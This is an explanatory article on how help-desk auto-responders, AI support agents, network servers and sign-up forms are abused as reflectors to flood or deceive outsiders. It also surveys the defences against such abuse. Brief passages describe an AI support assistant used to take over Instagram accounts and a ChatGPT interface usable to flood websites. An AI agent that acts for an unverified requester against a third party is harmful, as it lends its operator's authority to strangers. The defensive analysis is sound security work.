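# How AI customer service agents can be turned against people who never used them

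## What it means to turn a support agent against an outsider

Many companies use software to send the first reply when a customer writes in. The simplest kind is an auto-responder, which sends a set message ("we received your request") whenever an email or web form arrives. Increasingly, the software is an AI support agent, a language model that answers customers and may also take actions such as sending email or changing an account. Both kinds have to serve people who cannot log in, because being locked out is a common reason to ask for help. Many of these systems therefore take requests from anyone and accept whatever name or email address the sender gives. A stranger can enter somebody else's address, and the reply or action then affects a person who never contacted the company.

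In October 2025, this happened to the owner of a personal website. He received an email in an old inbox from the chat service Discord, with the subject "RE: Your payment method has expired". He had a Discord account but had never paid for anything on it or written to its support desk. Over three days he received emails like this from 17 companies, including Tinder and the scooter firm Lime. He had never used many of these companies. Several emails were labelled as notices from law enforcement, in countries as far apart as Norway and Madagascar. He explains in *Support Ticket #1*, his account of the episode, that the companies' own systems had sent the emails.

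### The four parties to a request

Each of those emails involved four parties. The requester is whoever submits the request, whatever name or address they give. The operator is the company whose name is on the reply, such as Discord. The platform is the company that supplies the help desk software, in this case Zendesk, and many operators share it. The outsider is the person harmed, who never used the system.

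Take the Discord email. The requester submitted a support request, gave the website owner's address as their own, and supplied the subject line about an expired payment. Discord's help desk accepted requests from people who had not logged in. Zendesk's software opened a ticket, the record that support staff work from, and automatically sent a confirmation to the address on it, with the subject line copied in. The confirmation left under Discord's support address and reached the outsider. The requester got nothing back, not even access to the ticket, according to Zendesk, which calls the practice relay spam: unwanted mail that carries a stranger's words but comes from a legitimate company's system. (Zendesk's notice uses "ticket requestor" for the person whose address the stranger typed in, who is the outsider here and the opposite of the requester.)

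People disagree about who was at fault. Zendesk describes relay spam as a possible side effect of a setting that operators choose, and denies that it is a vulnerability in its product. The website owner blamed a flaw in the platform's feature for anonymous requests. KrebsOnSecurity (2025), the site of the security journalist Brian Krebs, mainly blamed the operators, who could have prevented the abuse by validating addresses before replying. Each view has some merit, since the platform offered the setting and the operators switched it on, while the outsider had no setting to change.

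### Reflectors and unauthenticated requests

Network engineers dealt with this arrangement long before it appeared in help desks, and their terms fit here too. A reflector is an innocent system that sends its answer to a victim because the request listed the victim as its source. In 2001, Vern Paxson's *An Analysis of Using Reflectors for Distributed Denial-of-Service Attacks* described how attackers could bounce traffic off many internet servers so that the combined replies would swamp one target.

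The servers reply without proof of who is asking. *UDP-Based Amplification Attacks*, an alert from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, traces the problem to UDP, a basic internet protocol that sends data without first setting up a connection and does not validate the source address. An unauthenticated request is one that a system acts on without proof of who sent it. A support form that accepts any email address also takes unauthenticated requests, but the unverified address is an email address rather than a network address.

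The amplification factor measures how much a reflector sends to the victim for each unit the attacker sends to it. For network traffic, CISA divides the bytes of data in the answer by the bytes in the request. If a 60-byte request draws a 3,000-byte answer, the factor is 50, which is within the range of 28 to 54 that CISA gives for the domain name system, the internet's directory of names. A help desk is a weak amplifier by this measure, because one form produces one confirmation, a factor of 1 if the unit is the message.

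However, a reflector can do harm without amplifying anything. The flood reaches the victim from many unrelated senders, so blocking any one of them achieves little. Each sender handles only a small part of the traffic and may notice nothing odd. The help desk floods of 2025 and 2026 also worked this way. A Zendesk spokesperson told KrebsOnSecurity that the attack on Krebs had come in a "distributed, many-against-one manner".

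### Who is asking, and what they may do

A request could face two checks before it takes effect. The first, authentication, establishes who is asking. Authorization, as IEEE's *Authorization* explains, comes next and determines what that person may do. The US standards body NIST defines authorization as a right or permission to access a system resource. A bank customer who has proved her identity has passed the first check, but she is still not allowed to see her neighbour's statement.

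An email address typed into a form satisfies neither check, because anyone who knows the address can enter it. For evidence of who sent the request, the operator needs a further step, such as address verification, which holds the request until the owner of the address confirms it.

A company that uses an AI support agent has to keep track of another identity, the agent's own. NIST's concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026) treats the identification, authentication and authorization of agents as separate problems. Its authentication questions are about how an agent proves what it is and how a company manages the agent's keys. Getting these right is useful but still leaves the outsider exposed, because an agent with a verified identity and valid keys can be dealing with a requester whose identity nobody has checked.

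### What sender authentication can and cannot show

Email has its own checks to protect recipients from forged senders. They test whether a message really comes from the domain it names, which is the part of the address after the @ sign. Under SPF, a domain's owner publishes a list of the servers that may send its mail. Under DKIM, the sending system adds a cryptographic signature tied to a domain. A message passes DMARC only if SPF or DKIM succeeds for a domain that matches the one in the "From" address the reader sees.

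A reflected support email passes authentication checks, as it should. Discord's message to the website owner passed SPF, DKIM and DMARC because Discord's system had sent it. These checks don't verify who wrote the subject line or who asked for the message. Herr and Levine (2026) state in *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)*, the current version of the standard, that a pass shows the domain's owner authorised the use of the domain but does not guarantee that the message is "safe or desirable". Diana Brown, of the security research group Cisco Talos, found the same with unwanted notifications sent through GitHub and Jira, two services for software teams. The notifications passed all three checks because they came from the platforms' own servers. Microsoft's *Photo ZIP campaign targeting hospitality industry delivers Node.js implant* (2026) calls passing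 malicious mail through a trusted sender in this way "authentication laundering".

Sender authentication can shift some of the damage onto the operator. When an email passes authentication, mail providers count it towards the authenticated sender's reputation. If annoyed outsiders mark reflected emails as spam, their complaints count against the company's real support address, and its replies to genuine customers may start to land in spam folders. Zendesk had advised the website owner to mark the emails as spam, and he raised this objection. Its public notice a few days later recommended ignoring or deleting them.

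### The confused deputy

Norm Hardy described the fault underlying these cases in *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which tells a "nearly true story" from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare's customers used a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run. A customer could name a file to receive optional debugging output. Hardy and his colleagues had also set up the compiler to collect statistics on which language features people used and write them to a file in the system directory where the compiler was stored. To allow this, they gave the compiler a special permission, the "home files license", to write to files in that directory. The company's billing records were in the same directory.

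A user learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the destination for debugging output. When the compiler tried to open the file, the operating system allowed it because the compiler had permission to write in that directory. The debugging output overwrote the billing records, and Tymshare lost them.

The operating system's check worked as designed. UT Austin's *The Confused Deputy*, a lecture on a simplified version of the story, points out that the system tested whether the compiler had permission to write to the billing file, and the compiler did. The user had no such permission, so the system would have refused to open the file if it had tested the rights of the user who named it.

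Checking the user's rights every time would not have been enough, though. The statistics file also had to be protected from users, yet the compiler had to write to it no matter who was running the program. So the compiler needed its own authority for the statistics and the user's authority for the debugging output. Hardy explains that it had no way to specify which one to use.

Hardy rejected the obvious patches. If the compiler refused to write outside the user's directory, customers would lose a useful function. Banning access to the system directory would block people entitled to use it, and banning the billing file by name would leave every other sensitive file open. Tymshare did add a command that let a program "switch hats" between its two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two. At one point the rule for opening a file contained fourteen "ands" and "ors". Hardy came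 to favour capabilities, which are tokens that identify a file and grant the right to use it. A customer would give the compiler a token for the output file, but would have no token for the billing records without the right to use them.

A confused deputy is a program that uses its own authority for someone who has no right to what they ask. An auto-responder that accepts any address fits this description. The requester has no right to send mail as Discord, but Discord's help desk does, and it sent mail to an address the requester picked. This is worse than the Tymshare case in part because Hardy's user at least had rights the system could check, whereas an anonymous requester has established none. Tymshare also lost its own records, which gave it a strong reason to fix the fault, while much of the harm from a misused responder falls on people who are not the operator's customers and may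 not know whom to complain to.

The borrowed authority can be much larger with an AI support agent. In *LLM agents security duality*, a survey of research on agent security, Xu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) apply Hardy's idea to any agent that can use outside tools. They warn especially about permissions that are broader or last longer than the task needs. Their examples mostly involve hostile text that misleads the agent, but an agent can also harm an outsider without being misled, if it follows its instructions exactly while working for the wrong person.

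### Three kinds of harm

Flooding looks like the mildest harm. In an email flood, also called an email bomb, one address receives so many messages in a short time that its owner cannot use the inbox. No single message has to be dangerous. Krebs received thousands in a few hours. Malwarebytes' *Spammers abuse Zendesk to flood inboxes with legitimate-looking emails, but why?* (2026) describes a later wave in which some people reported more than 1,000 emails each. There were no reports of malicious links in those emails at the time.

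With a single message, a requester can pose as the outsider to the company and as the company to the outsider. Support staff at some of the 17 companies wrote to the website owner to ask what he wanted help with, as if he had contacted them. The subject line "Law Enforcement Data Demand For Your Discord Account" would look absurd from an unknown sender, but it is harder to dismiss when it comes from a real company's support desk.

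Harmful action on the outsider's account is the most serious of the three, and it requires a system that can do more than send preset replies. The thefts of Instagram accounts through Meta's support assistant are an example. One successful request can lock the owner out.

The harms need separate treatment because a remedy for one may do nothing for another. A cap on the number of emails limits a flood but doesn't prevent a single fraudulent account change. Removing the requester's subject line from confirmation emails removes the alarming words but doesn't reduce the number of emails.

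### Four questions to ask of each case

Four questions bring out which harms a given system makes possible.

1. Who chooses the recipient? In the Discord case the requester did, by filling in a form. A system that writes only to addresses whose owners have confirmed them takes that choice away.

2. Who chooses the words? Three of the 17 companies (Happy Wars, Five Below and Maya Mobile) left the requester's subject line out of the email. Their messages were a nuisance, but they threatened nobody with the police. The question is harder to answer for an AI support agent, which composes its reply partly out of what the requester has written.

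3. What limits the number? Zendesk told KrebsOnSecurity that it had rate limits against sudden bursts of requests, and thousands of emails got through anyway. It matters what a limit counts. If it counts the requests to each operator separately, hundreds of operators can all stay within it while they jointly bury one inbox.

4. Whose authority does the system use? Hardy's story suggests a test: could the requester have done the same thing alone, with only their own rights? Nobody outside Discord can send mail from its support address, and a stranger cannot change the email address on someone else's account. Where the answer is no, the system is lending out its own authority, and the operator needs proof that this requester is entitled to it.

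## Network attacks that bounce off innocent servers

Data crosses the internet in packets, and each packet's header holds a destination address and a source address. Routers, the machines that pass packets along, need only the destination address to deliver them. The sender fills in the source address, and a server that receives a request sends its answer there. If the sender enters another machine's address, which is called spoofing, the answer goes to that machine.

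Attackers use spoofing for denial of service, which means sending a machine or its connection so much traffic that it can't serve its real users. An attack from many machines at once is called distributed denial of service, or DDoS. *The Age of DDoScovery* (Hiesgen, Nawrocki and colleagues, 2024) describes the two dominant classes. In a direct-path attack, the attacker's machines send packets straight to the target, while a reflection-amplification attack goes through reflectors.

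Reflection works best with protocols that don't check the source address. TCP, one of the two main ways to carry web traffic, checks it by making both sides exchange a few short packets before any data moves. UDP skips that step, which suits services that handle one quick question and answer, such as setting a clock or looking up a domain name.

### How reflectors hide the attacker and spread the load

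Paxson defined a reflector as any machine that returns a packet when it receives one, such as a web server, name server or router. In the attack he analysed, the attacker uses a set of hijacked machines to send requests through a very large number of reflectors, perhaps a million.

The victim can see where the flood comes from, because the reflectors reply from their own addresses. This helps very little, since the reflectors are innocent and the requests they received carry the victim's address instead of the attacker's. To get closer to the attacker, the victim must persuade a reflector's operator to trace the incoming requests.

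If N hijacked machines each send requests at a rate F and divide them evenly among R reflectors, each reflector passes on N × F ÷ R. With 1,000 hijacked machines and a million reflectors, that is a thousandth of what one hijacked machine sends, so an alarm that looks for heavy traffic may never go off at any reflector. Some of the tracing methods proposed at the time also relied on heavy traffic and would have needed far longer to find a hijacked machine.

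A reflector can be useful to an attacker even if it sends out somewhat less traffic than it receives. As Paxson pointed out, this greatly widens the choice of usable systems.

Paxson considered five defences and thought only one was potentially viable for the internet of his day: filtering out, near the victim, the kinds of traffic the victim could do without. He rejected building tracing into the reflectors' own software because a very large number of machines would have needed an upgrade, and many of their owners had no direct incentive to make it.

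### Measuring amplification

In *Amplification Hell*, Christian Rossow (2014) measured how much attackers could amplify traffic using 14 UDP protocols. These protocols came from network services, old test services, file sharing, online games and the networks that criminals use to control infected computers. For each protocol, he looked for the request that drew the largest response relative to its own size, tried it on the public servers he had found, and averaged the results.

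He used two measures. The bandwidth amplification factor is the same ratio of bytes that CISA uses. The packet amplification factor is the number of packets the reflector sends to the victim divided by the number the attacker sends to the reflector.

NTP is the protocol that computers use to set their clocks. Many NTP servers had a debugging feature that listed their recent users. The request was 8 bytes long and the answer averaged about 4,455 bytes, which gives a bandwidth factor of about 557. An attacker who sent one megabit per second could therefore direct about 557 megabits per second at a victim. For the worst tenth of the servers, the factor reached 4,670, so the attacker needed only about 0.02% of the bandwidth that hit the victim.

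| Protocol | Use | Average bandwidth factor | Bandwidth factor, worst tenth of servers | Average packet factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NTP | Setting clocks | 556.9 | 4,670.0 | 3.84 |
| Quake 3 | Online games | 63.9 | 82.8 | 1.01 |
| SSDP | Finding devices on a network | 30.8 | 75.9 | 9.92 |
| DNS (open resolvers) | Looking up domain names | 28.7 | 64.1 | 1.32 |
| BitTorrent | File sharing | 3.8 | 10.3 | 1.58 |

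The two measures can differ. A Quake 3 server answered in about one packet, while an SSDP device sent a separate packet for each service it offered, about ten on average. Both measures matter to a defender because high packet rates and high bandwidth exploit different weaknesses in the target, according to Cloudflare's *DDoS Threat Report H1 2026* (2026). The packet factor is the closer model for email, where the number of messages usually does more harm than their size.

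Rossow also looked for real attacks in twelve days of traffic from a European internet provider with about a million users, and found 15 reflected attacks on its customers. The largest averaged 711 megabits per second from 330 reflectors and lasted three hours. Another used 16,339 reflectors for almost nine hours but delivered only 9 megabits per second in total. Each reflector sent an average of about 550 bits per second, roughly the text of one short sentence every second.

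Rate limits, which cap how often a server answers the same address, are much less effective when an attack uses many servers. Rossow calculated that if every server answered each address at most once per second, the limit would control attacks through protocols with few servers, but about 1.45 million NTP servers could still send one victim a combined 51.7 gigabits per second. A badly designed limit can also hurt the person it should protect, because an attacker who uses up a game player's allowance stops the server from answering that player.

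### Checking addresses where packets enter the network

Rossow called spoofing the root cause, and the most direct fix is to stop forged packets before they reach a reflector. In *RFC 2827*, Paul Ferguson and Daniel Senie (2000) described how internet providers could do this. Engineers usually call the document BCP 38, after its number in a series of best current practices.

A provider knows which block of addresses belongs to each customer network. The router on that customer's link checks the source address of every incoming packet and drops the packet if the address is outside the block. The check has to happen close to the sender, where the range of legitimate addresses is still narrow. Ferguson and Senie considered having routers test whether a reply would go back over the link the packet had arrived on, but decided against it because internet traffic often takes different routes in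 each direction.

The check doesn't stop a customer from forging a neighbour's address from the same block, although investigators then know which network to search. It also doesn't stop floods from genuine addresses. *LiHA* (2026) notes that this kind of filtering tests only whether a source is plausible, and proposes a cryptographic code in each packet that would prove which block of addresses it came from.

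### Making the requester prove the address

A server can also protect others without help from network providers by checking that the requester can receive replies at the address it claims. TCP does this in its opening exchange, called the handshake. The server sends a number to the claimed address and continues only if the requester acknowledges that number. An attacker who has forged the address never sees the number, because it goes to the victim. The victim still receives that first reply, but it is no larger than the packet that caused it.

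But the server's sequence number must be hard to guess. Paxson warned that some TCP software chose predictable numbers, so an attacker could complete the handshake without seeing the server's reply and make a web server send large files to the victim.

Designers can build a similar handshake into protocols that run over UDP, and Rossow found several protocols that had one. It works only if it covers every request that triggers a large response. Steam, a system for online games, required a handshake for lists of players but not for some other information, and the exempt requests still reached an amplification factor of 14.7. A handshake also adds delay, and designers can rarely add one to a protocol already in use without breaking older software.

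QUIC, a newer protocol for web traffic that most major browsers support, trades some safety for speed. It runs over UDP, and to save time, a QUIC server can send its certificate, the file that proves the website's identity, before it has confirmed the client's address. The internet standard for QUIC, the IETF's *RFC 9000*, therefore sets a limit. Until the client proves its address, the server may send at most three times as many bytes as it has received from that address. A first message of the minimum size, 1,200 bytes, allows a reply of up to 3,600 bytes, so an attacker who forges an address can multiply traffic by at most 3, compared with 557 for the average NTP server in Rossow's tests.

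A client normally proves its address by continuing the handshake, which it can do only after processing the server's reply. To get proof sooner, the server can send a token, a piece of data that is hard to guess, and wait for the client to return it. If a client changes address partway through a connection, as a phone does when it leaves a Wi-Fi network, the server must test the new address with fresh unpredictable data, and the cap applies again until the test succeeds. Without this rule, an attacker could open a connection from their own address and then redirect a large download to someone else.

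In *A Study of Deployed Defenses Against Reflected Amplification Attacks in QUIC*, Buchet and Pelsser (2025) tested servers in March 2024, using a second machine of their own as the victim. About 20% of the servers on IPv4, the older addressing system, exceeded the standard's cap, although the average amplification factor was only 2.4. On the newer IPv6, 83% of servers asked for a token first, and the average factor was 0.6. Some operators turn the token off because it adds a round trip, and certificates often don't fit into 3,600 bytes. When the study came out, engineers were discussing whether to raise the cap to five.

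That would weaken the cap, but even a badly enforced cap has left QUIC servers far less useful to attackers than the services Rossow measured.

### Why address checks spread slowly

BCP 38 is simple and more than 25 years old, yet many networks still don't apply it. Rossow reports Spoofer Project figures from August 2013 showing that 24.6% of the independently run networks that make up the internet fully allowed spoofing and another 13.9% partly allowed it. The project relies on volunteers to run its test software, so it covers only some networks. *Martians Among Us* (2025) cites an earlier study of a large European exchange, a site where networks swap traffic, in which 72% of members sent packets with source addresses that should never appear on the public internet. Misconfiguration can produce such packets without any attack, but a network that lets them out isn't checking source addresses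 properly.

The main reason seems to be that the filter mostly benefits people outside the network that installs it. The provider has to configure and maintain the filter, which may break some customers' services (Ferguson and Senie gave early mobile internet as an example). Its own customers remain exposed to reflected attacks, because those attacks can start in any network without the filter. Ferguson and Senie appealed to the good of the "Internet community as a whole" and to administrators' sense of responsibility. The one private benefit they could offer a provider was that attackers among its own customers would be easier to find.

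Hiesgen and colleagues add that companies can instead buy protection, in a market worth more than $1.5 billion. They argue that this has reduced the motivation to work together to fix the causes. A company that can pay for protection has less reason to campaign for filters in other people's networks.

Collective effort may still have helped somewhat. Network operators began a joint campaign against spoofing in 2021, and the security company Netscout credited it with a 17% fall in reflection attacks in 2022. Hiesgen and colleagues also saw declines of varying sizes between those years in their own data. They are wary of reports by companies that sell protection. Of 24 such reports covering roughly 2022, three described a fall in reflection attacks and two described a rise.

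### Reflection in 2026

Reflection now accounts for a small share of network attacks, but the share varies widely. Cloudflare, which protects more than 20% of the web, saw reflection off corporate directory servers grow by 580% between the first and second quarters of 2026 to become the third most common type of attack it recorded. By the third quarter it had fallen to 0.05% of network-layer attacks, according to Cloudflare's *DDoS Threat Report 2026 Q3* (2026). Reflection off name servers had meanwhile risen by 215%, to 3.43%.

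These two methods together made up about 3.5% of the 18.2 million network-layer attacks that Cloudflare stopped that quarter, or more than 600,000 attacks. Other reflection methods may add to that total. Cloudflare's report for the first half of the year gives a much larger figure, 34.3%, for attacks involving the domain name system, but this includes direct floods against name servers.

The largest attacks come from botnets, networks of hijacked devices. Cloudflare's *2025 Q3 DDoS threat report* (2025) describes one called Aisuru, with an estimated one to four million infected devices and attacks of up to 29.7 terabits per second. An attacker with that many machines has little need to multiply their traffic. NETSCOUT tied the attacks of late 2025, some as large as 30 terabits per second, to botnets and compromised devices. DigiCert, another seller of protection, found that direct-path attacks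 dominate and that attackers use reflection selectively to support them.

Systems built around language models can become reflectors too. In January 2025, the security researcher Benjamin Flesch reported a flaw that let a ChatGPT interface send large numbers of requests to a third party's website. He later said that OpenAI had disabled the interface, according to CyberScoop's *‘Severe’ bug in ChatGPT’s API could be used to DDoS websites*.

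### What carries over to customer support

BCP 38 has no direct counterpart for support forms, because a requester who types an outsider's email address into a form doesn't need to forge a packet. Their computer completes a normal TCP handshake, and the false address is part of the message itself. Paxson foresaw this kind of reflector. He noted that name servers and web proxies could still pass an attack along even if spoofing became impossible, but that their logs would then help to locate the machines sending the requests. A help desk's logs may help in the same way, but someone has to collect the evidence when it is spread across hundreds of companies that each hold a few lines.

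The handshake applies much better to customer service agents. Email verification follows the same logic, since only someone who can read mail at an address can confirm a request sent to it. It also has the same weakness, because the confirmation request is itself a message to the outsider. QUIC's designers could allow a few thousand unrequested bytes because a computer discards them using almost no resources. But if 300 companies each ask one person to confirm a request, that person gets 300 emails, even if every company is careful.

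Rossow's result on rate limits and the incentive problem both apply to customer service agents with little change. Verification takes some effort from the operator and may put off real customers, while much of the benefit goes to people who never dealt with the company. Encouragingly, a help desk platform can change a setting for many operators at once, whereas thousands of networks each had to adopt BCP 38.

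The harm from unwanted support emails is quite different, because they use up a person's time rather than network capacity. Suppose someone receives 1,000 support emails of 50 kilobytes each. That comes to 50 megabytes, about as much as the largest attack in Rossow's provider data delivered in half a second, and too little to count as a network flood. But if the owner of the inbox spends five seconds on each email, they lose more than 80 minutes and may still miss an important one.

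A person flooded with unwanted emails also has a worse last resort than a network under attack. The network can ask its provider to drop all traffic to the targeted address, which cuts off that address but spares the rest of the network. It can lift the block once the attack ends, and 96% of the attacks Cloudflare stopped in the third quarter of 2026 ended in under ten minutes. People have often used the same email address for years to receive bills, password resets and messages from family, so they can't simply switch it off. The unwanted emails also stay in the inbox until someone deals with them.

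Finally, a reflected packet does its damage by taking up capacity, and its contents hardly matter, but people read the messages they receive. A single email like Discord's supposed police demand can do harm through its words alone, though it would count as only one message under either of Rossow's factors.

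## Automatic email replies and sign-up forms

Every email carries two sender addresses. Readers see the one in the "From" line, and mail servers use the other, the return address, to report a failed delivery. Basic email lets a sender write anything for either address, just as a packet can carry a forged source address.

Suppose a spammer sends a million emails with a stranger's address as the return address. Some go to accounts that no longer exist, so the receiving servers send back failure notices, called bounces. Others reach people on holiday, whose software replies that they are away. If one email in twenty draws an automatic reply, the stranger receives 50,000 replies to emails they never sent. Mail administrators call this backscatter. The spammer may have used the stranger's address only to avoid using their own.

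Servers can avoid many bounces by refusing an undeliverable email while the sending machine is still connected. A server that accepts the email first and finds the problem later can report it only to the return address. Automatic replies are harder to avoid, because people set up auto-responders to answer mail.

### Rules for automatic replies

*Recommendations for Automatic Responses to Electronic Mail* (Moore, 2004), which engineers usually call RFC 3834, is a proposed internet standard for how auto-responders should behave. Most of its rules are recommendations, but one of its few strict requirements is that a responder must not blindly answer every message it receives.

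Some rules differ between personal and service responders. Personal responders answer for one person, for example with a holiday notice. Service responders, such as a help desk's auto-responder, handle requests sent to a service.

A personal responder should answer only the return address. It should ignore the "Reply-To" line, which people set with human replies in mind and which may point to a whole mailing list. A program can't judge whether everyone on that list should get a holiday notice. The "From" line is also unsuitable because it can list several people. Each incoming message should trigger a reply to at most one address, so that an attacker can't use the responder to multiply their mail. A service responder may also write to an address given inside the request, as long as the service's specification defines this precisely. Support forms rely on this exception when they write to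 whatever address the requester typed in.

Several rules about when not to reply are meant to prevent loops. If two people go on holiday and their responders answer each other's notices, the exchange can continue until somebody stops it. A responder should therefore ignore any message labelled as automatic. It must not reply when the return address is empty, because the reply would have nowhere useful to go. A holiday notice should go out only if the incoming message names the absent person as a recipient, which mailing-list messages often don't. Service responders should also ignore badly malformed requests, which may be spam or part of an attack.

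This only works if responders label their own mail. RFC 3834 defines a header for this, "Auto-Submitted: auto-replied", a line of technical information that most readers never see. An empty return address on the reply stops bounces from coming back. The subject line should show human readers that the message is automatic. Mail sent to a service's "From" address should reach the person who maintains the service, so that anyone who gets a misdirected reply can ask for a correction.

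A personal responder should not send the same notice to the same address more than once in several days, with seven days as the recommended default. A correspondent needs only one notice, and the limit also reduces the damage from loops and forged addresses. If someone sends 1,000 emails in a week under the same forged address, the responder sends one holiday notice instead of 1,000. Like the rate limits on network servers, the rule does little against a flood from many sources at once. It also doesn't cover service responders, presumably because two requests to a service may need two answers.

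A reply should also repeat little of the incoming message and, for personal responders, none of its attachments. Otherwise a spammer could send an email full of advertising or malware, give the victim's address as the sender, and have a respectable company's responder deliver the contents to the victim. However, Moore recommended copying all or part of the incoming subject line into the reply's subject, which was a sensible way to remind people which of their emails had prompted the reply. In 2025, a reply sent under Discord's name used a stranger's subject line in this way, and so delivered the stranger's words about a police demand to the website owner.

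Two further rules for services are close to what support desks would later need. Unless a service has good evidence that the owner of the address authorised the request, it should not send back more than a few kilobytes or do anything with side effects, such as adding the person to a mailing list. The size limit resembles QUIC's cap on data sent to an unverified address. Moore warned that all these measures could only limit the damage, because forged addresses leave a responder open to abuse unless it authenticates people before it replies.

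Web forms lack some of the evidence that the rules depend on. A form submission has no return address and no header to show that a program wrote it. The operator sees only a name, an email address and a message, all supplied by someone unknown.

### The 2003 warning about web forms

A year before RFC 3834 appeared, the computer scientists Jakobsson and Menczer described in *Untraceable Email Cluster Bombs* how an attacker could use web forms to flood someone's inbox. Many sites let visitors type in an email address to receive a newsletter, but had no way to check whether the address belonged to the visitor. If a program entered one person's address into a very large number of forms, the sites would act as reflectors, all sending email to that person. Jakobsson and Menczer called this a "poor man's DDoS" because the attacker wouldn't have to break into any computers first.

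They tested the idea on their own temporary accounts, each with 2 megabytes of storage, a typical limit for free accounts at the time. Once an account was full, further mail bounced. Many sites replied immediately, and a slower stream of newsletters, repeated confirmation requests and spam followed. Inboxes now hold thousands of times as much, so a flood is less likely to fill one, but the owner still has to find the important messages among the rest.

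Jakobsson and Menczer noted that even sites that ask for confirmation before subscribing someone would add to the flood, because confirmation requests fill an inbox just as newsletters do. They also doubted that laws against unwanted mail would deter anyone, because a malicious sign-up request looks the same as a genuine one.

Their main remedy was to have the visitor email the site, instead of the site emailing the address on the form. The site would show the visitor a link that opened a prepared email containing a number too hard to guess. When the visitor sent this email, the site would check that it came from a mail server matching the address on the form. Someone whose address another person had entered would receive nothing. Sender authentication has since made such a check more practical. The drawback is that visitors have to send an email from the right account before anything happens.

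The method also doesn't work for forms meant for contacting someone else, such as electronic greeting card forms. For these, the paper suggested CAPTCHAs, puzzles that are easy for people and hard for programs.

To protect victims directly, the paper proposed an "extended address book" of everyone a person had exchanged mail with. During a suspected flood, the mail server would set aside messages from anyone else. Victims could then keep corresponding with existing contacts, but they would miss messages from new ones.

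An attacker needs only a small share of the world's web forms to flood someone with email. If a million sites have forms and 99% are secure, the other 10,000 can still send one person 10,000 emails. Jakobsson and Menczer were therefore too optimistic when they expected such attacks to end once a majority of websites took precautions.

### The floods of 2016

Over one weekend in August 2016, attackers used bots to sign up more than 100 government email addresses to mailing lists, at over 1,000 requests a minute. The flood of email made the inboxes unusable for a considerable time, according to *Subscription Bombing* (2016) by Spamhaus, which publishes lists of spam sources that mail providers use to decide what to block. Attackers later flooded Spamhaus itself and Brian Krebs, who received a new confirmation every two or three seconds.

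About half of the activity involved new accounts at websites running the publishing software WordPress. The resulting emails contained login details and looked legitimate. Spamhaus concluded that responsibility extended beyond mailing list operators to anyone whose web form triggers an email. A similar flood of emails shut down email at the US investigative newsroom ProPublica for a day, and many of the confirmations came from WordPress sites.

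Some of the companies involved didn't know what they were sending. One mail service, which sends newsletters for other businesses, sent 81,000 confirmation requests to just nine addresses in two weeks, about 640 a day to each. Nobody noticed until Spamhaus began listing mail services as spam sources, according to *Ongoing subscription form abuse* (2016) by Word to the Wise, an email consultancy that attackers also flooded. Mail services usually detect spam by counting complaints, which works when a mailing annoys many people a little, but nine people can't produce many complaints, however badly the flood affects them.

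Spamhaus said it took no pleasure in listing the mail services, but the listings shifted part of the burden onto companies that could do something about the problem. Appeals to network providers' sense of responsibility had failed to do this for packet filtering. The mail services then shared lists of the targeted addresses and of the machines behind the sign-ups, and Spamhaus described most of the clean-up as quick and efficient.

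### Confirmed opt-in and its weakness

The mail industry's standard defense against false sign-ups is confirmed opt-in. The list sends one email to the address on the form and adds the address only if somebody clicks the link inside. This verifies the address, much as a handshake does on a network. Single opt-in adds every address without checking.

Confirmed opt-in limits a flood of emails. Suppose 1,000 weekly newsletters each receive a false sign-up for the same person. With single opt-in, the person gets 1,000 emails every week until they unsubscribe from the lists one by one. With confirmed opt-in, they get 1,000 confirmation emails, once. The first hour may be little different, though, because every list still sends an email.

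This helps to explain two statements by Steve Linford, the chief executive of Spamhaus, that seem to conflict. Krebs on Security (2016) quoted him blaming "badly-run 'open' lists" that subscribed people without checking for consent. In CircleID (2016), he said that most of the lists hit by the attack used confirmed opt-in and had sent only confirmation requests. Those requests added to the initial burst of email, while the open lists kept mailing people who had never signed up. A month later, Spamhaus acknowledged that confirmed opt-in hadn't helped much, because the confirmation requests alone were enough to overwhelm an inbox. Word to the Wise also wrote that confirmed opt-in "isn't a great solution for this".

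Spamhaus therefore also recommended a CAPTCHA, to stop bots before they could trigger the confirmation. In 2016, it expected this to foil most bots, but software has since become much better at solving such puzzles.

Few companies had taken either precaution. The Internet Society cites an audit of 200 top online retailers in which 6% used confirmed opt-in and 3% used a CAPTCHA. Both slow down sign-ups, and again they mostly benefit strangers. In a comment that the data company Experian reproduced, Linford explained that Spamhaus advised confirmed opt-in "very strongly" but could not require it.

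If the mail service had sent each address no more than ten confirmations a day, the nine people would have received at most 1,260 between them, 98% fewer than the 81,000 they did receive. The service would have to count confirmations across all its customers instead of separately for each newsletter. The limit would rarely affect genuine subscribers, since few people sign up for more than ten newsletters in a day.

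### Harm without a malicious link

Recent email floods have often served as cover for fraud. In *Subscription Bombing* (2026), Payer and Wüest analysed 24 real campaigns totalling 46,970 unwanted emails. They list harassment, distraction and preparation for impersonation among the attackers' aims. According to Heaton's summary in *Subscription bombing* (2026), the average flood delivered 1,957 emails, at 1,516 an hour, to people who normally received fewer than ten an hour. About 92% of the emails passed SPF and 74% passed DKIM. More than 70% received the lowest score on Microsoft 365's spam scale, so they would go to the inbox by default.

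Those low scores are understandable, because each email is a normal message from a real company when a filter examines it on its own. Blocking individual senders doesn't help much either. Alger (2025) reports a case from the security company Darktrace in which one person received more than 150 emails from 107 domains in under five minutes. A filter that blocked every domain after its first email would still have let 107 emails through.

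An attacker can use this volume of email to hide one important message. *Week 6* (2026), a warning from Switzerland's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), describes criminals who have already got into somebody's bank or shopping account and triggered a transaction. The bank or shop sends its usual alert, which arrives among hundreds or thousands of newsletter confirmations. If an inbox shows 50 messages at a time, 1,516 emails an hour will push the alert off the first screen in about two minutes.

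The Swiss security company xorlab found that roughly 90% of the flood emails in its data came from non-personal addresses such as "noreply@" or "news@". Holding all mail from such addresses would stop most of a flood, but it could also hold an alert from the person's bank, since companies often send automatic notices from the same kind of address. A person being flooded is probably better off checking their bank and shopping accounts directly than searching their inbox.

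The defence can also do damage, as it did during an attack on a US manufacturer that Laguilles (2026), in *Guardian Digital logs 158,699 blocks in email flood*, reported in December. Guardian Digital, which provided the manufacturer's email security, counted 158,699 blocking events over three days. It said it refused 98,060 delivery attempts before inspecting their content and held or discarded another 60,639 messages after inspection. The total includes repeated attempts to deliver the same message, so the number of different emails was smaller. The records did not show that anyone had broken into an account.

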